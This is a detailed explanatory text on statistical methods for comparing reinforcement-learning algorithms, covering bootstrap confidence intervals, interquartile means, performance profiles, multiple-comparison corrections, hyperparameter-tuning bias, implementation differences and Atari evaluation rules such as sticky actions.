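Sun and colleagues, whose microrobots learned to navigate in minutes, report their statistics in unusual detail. They made ten runs per setting and treated each run as one observation. To compare final returns, they first averaged each run's returns over its last 50 training iterations. They also label their error bars, which readers need because one figure uses standard deviations for computation times and 95% intervals for learning curves.

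Their intervals are the mean ± 1.96 standard errors. They compared these with intervals from five runs and with a percentile bootstrap of 1,000 resamples, and took the close agreement as a sign that the results were robust. But neither check could show that the intervals were too narrow, because the bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow with so few runs, and using five runs makes the problem worse. For normally distributed scores, the mean ± 1.96 standard errors covers the true mean about 92% of the time with ten runs and 88% with five. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the value from Student's t-distribution for ten runs, would have made the intervals 15% wider without extra computation.

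Corazza and colleagues trained agents on simulated medical treatment and traffic lights, with enough runs for the bootstrap to work well. They resampled 50 training seeds 50,000 times and calculated a separate percentile interval at each checkpoint. With 50 runs, such an interval is only about 3% narrower than a t-interval. Where every seed succeeded or every seed failed, a bootstrap interval would have had zero width, so they used the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still gives a sensible range. It extends from 93% to 100% for 50 successes in 50 runs, and would start at 57% for five successes in five.

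## Combining many tasks into one result

Five runs of one task provide very little data for a bootstrap to resample, but a benchmark of 26 games with five runs each provides 130 scores. Researchers can combine these scores to get a usable confidence interval even when each game has too few runs for its own. They first have to put the scores on a common scale, choose a summary statistic, and decide how much weight to give each task. Each of these choices can change which algorithm ranks first.

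### Putting the scores on one scale

An average of raw Atari scores mostly reflects the games with the largest numbers, such as Star Gunner in the HTS-RL results. *Normalisation* rescales the scores on each task so that two reference points become 0 and 1. On Atari the usual references are an agent that acts at random and an average human player:

$$x = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

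If random play earns 100 points and a human earns 1,100, an agent with 600 points gets 0.5.

Some papers divide by another algorithm's score instead, and the choice of that algorithm can change which one ranks first. Suppose A scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and B scores 20 on both. Dividing by A's scores gives B 2 and 0.5, an average of 1.25, so B looks 25% better. Dividing by B's scores gives A 0.5 and 2, also an average of 1.25, so A looks 25% better. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) avoid favouring one algorithm by using each as a baseline and averaging the results.

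Weak baselines cause a further problem, because dividing by a small baseline score gives a huge result. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, papers usually divided by PPO's scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that this made the average depend heavily on a few games. They recommend rescaling by the estimated minimum and maximum score of each game instead.

### Why the mean and the median mislead

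Human-normalised scores can be very large. In the full-length Atari benchmark, which trains agents for 200 million frames, DreamerV2 and M-IQN both scored above 50 on James Bond. That one game adds at least 0.9 to each agent's mean over 55 games, while an agent that played every game at human level would have a mean of 1.

Many researchers therefore report the median of the task averages. On 26 games, the median is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th highest scores, so an algorithm's scores on its 12 worst games could all drop to zero without changing it.

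The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose the true averages on three tasks are 0, 0.2 and 2, and only the middle task is noisy. Its measured score is −0.1 or 0.5, equally often. The measured median is then 0 or 0.5, which averages 0.25, although the true median is 0.2. Running each task more times reduces this bias, but adding more tasks doesn't remove it.

### A hundred runs on each of 26 games

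To measure these effects, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each Atari 100k game. They tested DrQ with two exploration settings and trained DER another 100 times per game to check their confidence intervals. The 18,200 runs took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days. Most earlier papers on this benchmark used three or five runs per game.

They then drew small sets of runs from the hundred to see what a lab with a smaller budget would have reported. The medians varied so much that the published ranking of DER and OTR may have been in the wrong order. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over DrQ. This bias differed in size and direction between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

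In another test, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. They needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement in the median and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They concluded that reliable medians on Atari 100k require 50 to 100 runs per game, far more than most laboratories can run.

### Five tools and a worked example

Their remedy is to use other summaries and give each one an interval. Suppose two algorithms have two runs on each of six tasks, with these normalised scores:

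| Task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2 |
| 6 | 10, 14 | 2, 4 |

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools all the runs, drops the lowest and highest quarter, and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(K)}$ are the $K$ pooled scores in order and $k = \lfloor K/4 \rfloor$, then

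$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{K-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{K-k} x_{(i)}.$$

For A, this drops three zeros and the scores 1.1, 10 and 14, and the other six average 0.58.

A *performance profile* is a curve that gives the share of runs above each score $\tau$. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each,

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

If one algorithm's curve is never below another's, the first algorithm is at least as good at every level. On large benchmarks the curves usually cross, as they do here.

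The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target $\gamma$, usually 1, and gives no credit for exceeding it:

$$\text{OG} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n}\max(\gamma - x_{m,n},\,0).$$

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other on the same task, averaged over tasks. If $p_m$ is that chance on task $m$, then

$$\text{PI} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}.$$

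The experimenter estimates each $p_m$ by comparing every pair of runs and counting a tie as half a win.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.38 | 0.98 | A |
| Median of task averages | 0.60 | 0.53 | A |
| IQM | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| Share of runs above 0.1 | 75% | 100% | B |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 58% | 42% | A |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.38 | B |
| Probability of beating the other | 44% | 56% | B |

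A's mean comes almost entirely from task 6, and its median doesn't reflect its failures on tasks 1 and 2. B is the safer choice across these tasks, but A is the better choice for a user who cares about task 6, and none of these summaries account for which tasks matter to the user.

The fifth tool, the *stratified bootstrap*, produces the confidence intervals. It resamples the runs separately within each task, recomputes the summary from the whole resampled table, and repeats this thousands of times to get a percentile interval.

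Three runs of one task have only 27 resamples, but three runs on each of 26 games have $27^{26}$, or about $10^{37}$. Pooling also makes the estimate of the standard error much more reliable. It doesn't correct the shrinkage within each task, where three runs still give resamples with only two-thirds of the proper variance. For normally distributed scores with equal spread on every task, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval works out at roughly:

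| Runs per task | One task | Mean over 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |

The checks by Agarwal and colleagues fit this pattern. Treating 200 runs of DER as the truth, they found that percentile intervals for the median and the IQM were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Many intervals for single-game averages were still too narrow with 30 runs.

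The IQM also needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. For SPR, the expected IQM changed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the expected median.

### Three benchmarks re-examined

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on three benchmarks. On the full-length Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment, most algorithms had five runs per game. M-IQN's developers had claimed a higher median than Rainbow, but the two intervals overlapped considerably. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimiser also overlapped, although researchers considered C51 substantially better than DQN. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the summary statistic, and the profiles showed why. For example, more of IQN's runs than Rainbow's exceeded score thresholds of 2 and higher, but fewer exceeded lower thresholds.

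The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated movement tasks, and recent papers had used six of them. All but one of the algorithms in the comparison were said to beat at least one of the others. When the analysis included uncertainty, most of them did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were said to beat.

UCB-DrAC had been reported to outperform PLR on Procgen, but with ten runs per game, its probability of beating PLR was only 40–50%. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities between 50% and 70%. A 60% probability can still reflect a real improvement, since it describes single runs rather than averages. The probability also ignores the size of the gain, so an algorithm that is always 1% better gets the same 100% as one that is always twice as good.

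### Use since 2021

These tools are now common in reinforcement-learning papers. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) used the IQM and a performance profile to compare three algorithms on Atari 100k. Its own method, MeanQ-BBF, had an IQM of 0.96, against 0.84 for BBF and 0.72 for a scaled-up BBF. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games, but two equally good algorithms would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Its 19 wins against the scaled-up version are better evidence, since equally good algorithms would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time.

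Some papers have adapted these methods to language models. *TRACER* (2026) trains language-model agents to decide how much of each tool's output to keep. It computes the IQM of the tokens the agents use and resamples within difficulty levels instead of within games.

Researchers who use these summaries do not always do the ten runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) used three seeds on each of 56 Atari games, with 50,000 stratified resamples, and described the procedure as statistically rigorous. By the calculation above, such an interval for the mean would contain the true value about 89% of the time, and more resamples would not raise that figure.

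### What trimming leaves out

The IQM needs fewer runs partly because it ignores the most variable scores, which may be the ones that matter. Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Cliff World, for instance, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. They argue that dropping these runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They consider the IQM most useful across collections of tasks, where it removes games that are trivial or nearly impossible for every agent.

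Runs of a single task differ only by luck, so trimming removes the luckiest and unluckiest runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) took the interquartile mean (IQM) over nine seeds, dropping the two best and two worst, because the returns had heavy tails or two peaks. An algorithm that fails in two of nine runs can then score the same as one that never fails, although a 22% failure rate would matter to most users.

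Pooling over tasks doesn't fully solve this, as *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper compared seven ways of exploring 13 environments, and one version of its method collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. On one of them, AntMaze-H, that version scored 0.091 with a standard deviation of 0.249, while the best version scored 0.323. For coverage, the unstable version ranked second by IQM, third by the mean of the published task averages, and fifth by the median.

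Yang and colleagues argue that this favors the IQM, because it reports typical performance. They attribute the low median to the failed seeds, which is only partly right. AntMaze-H was the unstable version's worst task anyway, so failing there could not lower its median. The drop came from the other maze, PointMaze-H, where its average was 0.774. An average of 0.90 there would have raised its median from 0.825 to 0.869, enough for second place. The failures on PointMaze-H therefore lowered the median, but the worse ones on AntMaze-H did not, while both lowered the mean.

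Jordan and colleagues chose the mean because it includes the low scores that matter to someone who needs an algorithm to work on every problem. Agarwal and colleagues suggest averaging only the lowest 25% of runs, which gives 0 for A and 0.3 for B in the worked example. For language-model agents, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run, the mean of the worst fifth, and the share of runs above a threshold.

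These measures need more runs because each depends on fewer scores. Even with 20 seeds, Tomilin and colleagues had confidence intervals of about 30% on their hardest tasks, because agents occasionally failed to learn them. A sensible compromise is to report the IQM for typical performance alongside the mean or a low-tail measure. If the two rank different algorithms first, the profile will usually show where the difference arises.

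### Which tasks, and how much each one counts

A stratified bootstrap keeps the list of tasks fixed, so its interval reflects the variation expected from new runs on the same 26 games, but not from a different choice of games. Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the tasks along with the runs, as if the games were a sample from a larger population, and got much wider intervals.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, showed how often the choice of tasks changes the winner. They compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, without practising in the environment. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, came first on the full set of 57 datasets for continuous control. They then drew 2,000 random subsets of each of several sizes and counted how often another algorithm won on both the IQM and the optimality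 gap:

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

They also searched the subsets and found benchmarks of 10 or 12 datasets on which ACT, DT or BCQ clearly won. A well-known earlier paper had used 12 datasets. A researcher who chooses the tasks after seeing the results could therefore support several different conclusions, each with a proper IQM and a reasonable number of tasks.

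Tasks can also carry unequal weight by accident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests Atari agents on modified games and first averages the scores across each game's variants, so that a game with many variants doesn't count more than once. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) gives every app equal weight when it scores agents that operate software. Its hierarchical bootstrap resamples the scenarios within each app and then the attempts within each scenario.

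Weighting tasks equally can still favour one algorithm. Suppose algorithm A scores 1 and 0 on two tasks, while algorithm B scores 0 and 0.5. With equal weights, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.25. Jordan and colleagues also used *adversarial weighting*, which treats the choice of weights as a game in which one player picks algorithms to raise the score and the other picks weights to lower it. In this example, the solution gives the first task a weight of one-third and the second a weight of two-thirds, so the algorithms tie at one-third.

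### Comparing several algorithms at once

Eight algorithms form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and an experimenter tested every pair at the 5% level, at least one test would give a false positive about half the time. The chance of at least one such error in a set of tests is called the *family-wise error rate*.

The Bonferroni correction works because the chance of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the tests' separate error rates, however the tests are related (*Boole's inequality*). For 28 pairs, each test has to use a threshold of 0.05/28, or 0.18%, and keeping 80% power then takes about twice as many runs as without the correction. An experimenter who only wants to compare a new algorithm with seven others needs seven tests and about 60% more runs than without the correction, provided the plan is fixed in advance. A less strict approach limits the *false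 discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals over significance tests with two outcomes, which are easy to misread. But a reader who ranks six algorithms by their intervals still makes 15 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) suggests ranking the models again in every bootstrap resample, which gives an interval for each model's rank.

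*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) combines the correction with a way to save runs. It starts with a few runs per algorithm, often five, and adds more only for comparisons that are still undecided. Checking the results repeatedly would normally raise the false positive rate, but the test's thresholds account for this. On HalfCheetah, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO. On Hopper, the test separated SAC from DDPG and TRPO with ten runs, but found no difference between SAC and PPO with 30. In 5,000 simulated comparisons of ten algorithms, the family-wise error rate for differences in means was 4.7%.

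AdaStop works on one task at a time, and Mathieu and colleagues say that how to correctly combine results across Atari games is an open problem. They computed IQM intervals for the same Atari results in three ways, one of which corrected for multiple comparisons. The narrowest intervals gave a clear ranking, but the other two sets were too wide to support any conclusion. As a middle course, they suggest grouping similar games, such as mazes or easy games, and treating the scores in each group as coming from one distribution.

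### Why another study asked for up to 100 seeds

Jordan and colleagues tested the bootstrap against a much more precise standard. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic environments, a total of some 37 million runs, and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 artificial experiments from these runs for each of six sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and computed a confidence interval for each algorithm's mean normalised score. An experiment failed if any of its eight intervals missed the true value.

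With 100 seeds per pair, the average interval was 0.150 wide with equal weights and 0.183 wide with adversarial weights, on a scale where scores usually lie between 0 and 1. The paper's text and figure caption give different seed counts for valid intervals. According to the text, equal weights reach the target failure rate of 5% only above 100 seeds. The caption gives 50 seeds for equal weights, 10 for adversarial weights, and 100 for a mixture that applies adversarial weights only to the environments. The paper's advice to use at least 100 seeds is therefore safe for all three, though equal weights need fewer according to the caption. Adversarial intervals are valid with 10 seeds mainly because they are too wide to separate the algorithms.

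*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), which introduced the procedure this study builds on, recommended even more runs. Agarwal and colleagues put the figure at 1,000 to 10,000 per task and offered their own tools for experiments with only a handful of runs.

Part of the width comes from the correction for multiple comparisons. Boole's inequality requires dividing the 5% error rate by eight, but Jordan and colleagues divided it by 112, the number of algorithm–environment pairs, because dividing by eight left too many failures with few seeds. If the resampled means are roughly normal, the effect on the equal-weight interval is:

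| Error rate divided by | Standard errors on each side | Width with 100 seeds | Seeds for equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.084 | 100 |
| 8 | 2.73 | 0.117 | 195 |
| 112 | 3.51 | 0.150 | 320 |

But wider intervals should make failures less common, so the correction can't explain why ten seeds were too few. Using the mean instead of the IQM can't explain it either, because on Atari the stratified bootstrap came close to 95% coverage for the mean too, with five to ten runs.

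Requiring all eight intervals to be right is more demanding, since eight independent 95% intervals would all be right only 66% of the time. But dividing by 112 more than offsets this. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in all 14 environments, ten seeds would give a failure rate of about 1%.

The most likely explanation is that the environments did not contribute equally to the variance. If one environment supplied nearly all of an algorithm's variance, the algorithm's interval would effectively depend on ten scores instead of 140, and the failure rate would rise to about 7%. Dividing by a weak baseline's score could cause this imbalance, and rare failed runs would make it worse. Atari 100k has more tasks, and its reference scores are fixed, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate them. The check on Atari was also easier to pass because it used one algorithm and treated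 the average of only 200 runs as the true value.

Ten runs per task are therefore reasonable for a single confidence interval across a benchmark of many tasks, if no one task dominates the variance. For the mean over a few tasks where runs occasionally fail, 50 or 100 runs per task are more realistic.

### When the benchmark costs too much

Finding the best algorithm takes more runs than getting a valid interval. Jordan and colleagues counted how many algorithms had intervals that overlapped the top performer's. Algorithms with clearly different performance needed fewer seeds, and adding environments helped, but identifying the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per pair.

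Their criterion, that the intervals must not overlap, requires more seeds than necessary. Two intervals that each extend 3.51 standard errors from their means stop overlapping only when the means are 7.0 standard errors apart. Testing all 28 differences with a Bonferroni correction requires a gap of only 4.4 standard errors, which takes about 40% as many seeds. That is still far more seeds than most budgets allow when one run takes hours.

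They conclude that researchers often lack the resources for rigorous benchmarking, and should both weaken their claims about rankings and add controlled experiments that test how an algorithm works. Of 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 131 compared performance and only 51 included such an experiment.

For example, researchers tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it usually visits. They used a small maze of four rooms, where they could calculate the best possible value of every position and compare it with the value the agent had learned. Agents that started episodes in rarely visited positions improved over more of the maze than agents that received a bonus for novelty. None came close to the optimum, possibly because their learning step size never decreased, which a further experiment could test. A benchmark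 score would have shown only which method earned more reward. The experiment still used 100 runs per condition, but these took little computation in such a small maze.

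## Tuning, code and hardware: differences that more seeds do not remove

More runs shrink *random error*, the part of a result that changes from one set of seeds to the next, but not *systematic error*, which is the same in every run. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, but a bug in one program lowers its score by 300 points in every run. If the standard deviation across runs is 700 points, a t-test on five runs of each will give a significant result about one time in ten. With 100 runs of each, it will do so 86% of the time, and a typical 95% interval for the gap will be about 105 to 495 points, which excludes the true difference between the algorithms, zero.

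### One algorithm in three programs

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO with three public implementations, using the same policy network (two layers of 64 units) in each. The means and standard errors over five runs were:

| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

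On HalfCheetah, the mean scores of the best and worst implementations differ by almost six standard errors, so unlucky seeds are very unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI's implementation had the lowest mean on HalfCheetah but the highest on Hopper, so it isn't simply a bad version of the algorithm.

Three DDPG implementations averaged 4198, 2771 and 1573 on HalfCheetah, while PPO averaged 2201. Whether PPO beats DDPG therefore depends on which DDPG code a researcher uses, although with only five runs, PPO's lead over the weakest implementation could be due to chance.

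Giving every algorithm the same network doesn't make a comparison neutral either. These are HalfCheetah scores for different policy networks, where tanh and ReLU are two common functions that the units apply to their inputs:

| Policy network | TRPO (original code) | PPO | DDPG (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 units, tanh | 1939 | 2201 | 5325 |
| 64 and 64 units, ReLU | 3041 | 2971 | 4198 |
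| 400 and 300 units, default function | 1791 | −1180 | 5579 |

PPO performed far worse with the large network, while DDPG, if anything, did better. Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the policy about 34 times as much with the large network as with the small one, measured by KL divergence. They suggest that PPO may need a different learning rate or a different limit on its updates. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but PPO's drop and TRPO's gain from ReLU are too large for that.

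One recommended check is whether a new copy of a baseline reproduces the original scores. This takes little work, but it depends on the original paper describing everything that produced those scores. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison in which SAC beat DDPG on HalfCheetah. They used 30 runs instead of the original five, and SAC's mean came out lower than published. Several examples in the released code had the agent act at random for the first 10,000 steps, which the paper did not mention. Adding this phase brought the mean close to the published figure, but the spread was still wider. The closest match came when they deliberately kept only the best five of the 30 seeds.

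The original DDPG results may also have been too low because code wrapped around the simulator could treat an episode cut off by the time limit as if the agent had reached a final state, with no further reward to come. With better settings and without the random phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Running more seeds of the original set-up would not have revealed the time-limit error or the effect of these changes.

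### How the search for settings raises a score

Reinforcement learning algorithms have more and more hyperparameters. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count three for the original Q-learning, 16 for DQN, 25 for Rainbow and 34 for Agent57. Experimenters usually try several combinations and report the best. This raises the score, partly because the settings are better and partly through luck.

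Suppose an average combination scores 5,000 points, with a standard deviation of 1,000 across runs, and the experimenter tries each combination five times. Each measured average then has a standard error of 447. The winner's expected score depends on how many combinations compete:

| | Best of 5 combinations | Best of 50 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All equally good: tuning seeds | 5,520 | 6,010 |
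| All equally good: new seeds | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True quality varies by 500: tuning seeds | 5,780 | 6,510 |
| True quality varies by 500: new seeds | 5,430 | 5,840 |

If an experimenter tries 50 hyperparameter combinations for a new algorithm and five for an equally good baseline, the new algorithm will lead by about 490 points on the tuning seeds even when tuning makes no difference. Testing on new seeds removes that lead. When the combinations do differ, with a standard deviation of 500 points between them, the larger search also finds better ones, and the new algorithm still leads by about 400 points on new seeds. Only equal search budgets remove this remaining lead.

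Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured the drop on real tasks. They used DEHB, an automatic search method, to tune PPO on Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-jointed arm in as few steps as possible. When DEHB tested each hyperparameter combination on a single seed, the combinations it selected averaged 71 steps during tuning and 341 on ten new seeds. Random search did better on the new seeds, averaging 137 steps, up from 78 during tuning.

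Using more tuning seeds did not reliably prevent worse results in testing. With three seeds per combination, random search averaged 88 steps in tuning and 99 in testing, but with five, DEHB went from 79 in tuning to 465 in testing. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over several seeds also makes the search harder. They warn against reporting a new method on its tuning seeds and the baselines on fresh ones, because only the new method then benefits from luck in tuning.

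Search budgets can also differ greatly. IDAAC, an algorithm for Procgen, was originally tuned with 810 runs. With 16 runs, the tuning method DEHB found settings that had a better average rank over three Procgen games, and with 64 runs it did better still. This suggests that a careful search doesn't need hundreds of runs, although three games are a small test.

### Separate tuning for each task

Retuning can even reverse a published ranking. The SiMPLe algorithm beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, but was then beaten by DER, which is Rainbow with settings chosen for short training. For example, DER updates its network after every step instead of every four, and its learning targets cover ten steps of reward instead of three.

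In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) studied how well good settings carry over between algorithms, amounts of training and games. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and a version of DrQ on 26 Atari games, with five seeds each, about 108,000 runs in total. The best values mostly carried over from one algorithm to the other, but mostly not from 100,000 steps to 40 million frames, and they differed most between games. The best batch sizes for Kangaroo were among the worst for Gopher, and vice versa.

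Tuning for each game separately would allow for these differences, but it requires a reliable choice of settings on every game. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times with each combination of settings, then drew smaller samples to simulate 10,000 papers. With three runs per combination, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 54% in Cliff World. With 30 runs the error rates were still 22% and 14%, and they fell to 1% or less only with 100.

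They instead choose one combination for all tasks. The experimenter tries each combination a few times on every task, puts the scores on a common scale, picks the combination with the best average, and runs only that one again, perhaps 100 times. Pooling the tasks makes the choice more reliable for the same number of runs, and it also reveals which algorithms depend on retuning for each task. A neural-network version of Q-learning looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but with a single combination it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

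Adkins and colleagues turn this dependence into a number. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the normalised score of combination $h$ on task $e$, and there are $M$ tasks, an algorithm's *hyperparameter sensitivity* is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h).$$

Suppose one hyperparameter combination scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85, while the best single combination averages 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

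They applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale some of its inputs or learning signals. For each version, they tested 625 combinations of four hyperparameters, with 200 runs per combination on each of five simulated movement tasks. This took more than 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 GPU-years. No variant clearly raised the tuned score while lowering sensitivity, although researchers had expected such rescaling to make PPO easier to tune. Three of the variants rescale PPO's estimates of how much better an action was than expected. All three raised the tuned score but also raised sensitivity, two of them by more than the score. In a paper that reported only tuned scores, all three would look like improvements.

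Adkins and colleagues excluded combinations that diverged in more than 10% of runs. For the rest, they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge, which overstates the performance of settings that occasionally fail. The sensitivity values apply only to these five tasks and this grid of settings.

### What a fairer comparison costs

Using separate seeds for tuning and testing is the remedy that takes the least compute, since only the winning combination needs new runs. But the resulting interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of settings, so 100 test runs can give a precise score for a mediocre combination. In their guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling the tuning runs many times and picking a winner each time. This shows how much the tuned score varies, without any new training. However, if each resample reports the winner's average on the same runs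 that selected it, as they describe, the upward bias remains. Choosing the winner with some of the runs and scoring it with the others would avoid this.

Equal search budgets require more computation because every baseline needs its own search. At 64 runs per search, tuning four baselines separately on six tasks takes 1,536 runs before the final evaluation. Patterson and colleagues ask for at least the same number of combinations of settings per algorithm, such as six learning rates for one and three learning rates with two values of a second setting for another. Eimer and colleagues add that all searches need comparable hardware if the budget is in hours instead of steps. They also want papers to report the search ranges, the budget and both sets of seeds.

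On small tasks, tuning on separate seeds can take a modest number of runs. Reveron-Fonseca tuned the learning rates of two new networks on three seeds not used in the evaluation, which took 18 of the 128 runs in the second part of the grid-world audit.

A more radical remedy is to leave the user no settings to choose. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* calls an algorithm *complete* if it needs only basic facts about the environment, such as the number of possible actions. A complete algorithm can fix its hyperparameters, adapt them during training, or draw them at random. As an extreme example of the problem with tuning, the paper describes an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning could then find the best policy before training started, and the algorithm would be credited for the result of tuning.

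In the paper's experiments, each run drew its settings at random from fixed ranges, so a high score meant that good settings were easy to find. Two algorithms that adjust their own step size scored 0.46 and 0.44, and PPO came last of 11 with 0.05, although all the algorithms did nearly as well as possible when tuned properly. These scores are useful to people who can't tune at all. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a data centre's cooling system, whose operator may not be able to try even a handful of settings. But the experimenters choose the ranges, and a range that includes many bad values will lower an algorithm's score. The experiment also took 10,000 runs for each of 165 pairs of algorithm and environment, which is practical only on very simple tasks.

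### The rules of the environment

The original Atari games are almost entirely deterministic, so repeating a sequence of actions leads to the same score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much this can matter by comparing DQN with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and replays it. The comparison used both the ordinary games and games with *sticky actions*, where at each time step there is a 0.25 probability that the game repeats the previous action instead of using the agent's new one.

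| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 |
| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the ordinary versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scores about twice as much as DQN. More seeds would only confirm that lead, but it disappears when the agent has to react to what happens in the game.

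*No-op starts* are a milder alternative. According to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), the game begins with a random number (0 to 30) of "do nothing" actions. The agent then has full control, but everything after the start is still deterministic. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well with no-op starts, and that these starts have no effect in Freeway.

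For ordinary learning algorithms, the choice of rule seems to affect scores more than rankings. In the experiments published with *Dopamine* (2018), a software library for such work, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of Rainbow and DQN, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN. A paper therefore usually puts its own method at a disadvantage if it tests that method with sticky actions but copies a baseline's score from a no-op experiment. Experiments also differ in whether a training episode ends when the agent loses a life or only when the game is over. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) gives agents all 18 joystick actions, whereas many earlier papers allowed only those that have an effect in the game.

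A time limit can change what a comparison measures. Reveron-Fonseca's network with memory scored 25 points higher than the smaller one. The gap was real, but it was weaker evidence for the value of memory than it looked, because most of it came from having access to the time. Episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, so information about elapsed time helped an agent, and a network with memory can count steps. The equally large network without memory that received the time came within 3.3 points on new maps.

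### Repeatable runs and replicable results

A run is *repeatable* if the same program, seed and machine produce the same numbers. A result is *replicable* if new runs with new seeds lead to the same conclusion. Fixing the seed helps only with repeatability, and only where the hardware allows it. Reveron-Fonseca's runs on a laptop CPU reproduced every weight bit for bit, unlike the GPU-trained portfolio agents in the first section.

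Suppose algorithm A beats B on 30% of seeds. If a researcher happens to use one of those seeds and publishes the code, everyone who runs it on a deterministic machine will see A win. The result is repeatable even though B wins on most seeds.

Fixed seeds are more useful for controlled comparisons, provided the agent and the environment have separate random-number generators. Patterson and colleagues give the example of two networks of different sizes in PuddleWorld. If each program uses a single generator, the larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, so the two agents start in different places. With separate generators they get the same starting positions, which makes pairing by seed more effective.

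Running new seeds tests whether a result holds for one implementation, but a claim about an algorithm also has to hold for other implementations. Henderson and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah. More runs would have given a more precise mean for each one without bringing the three means closer together.
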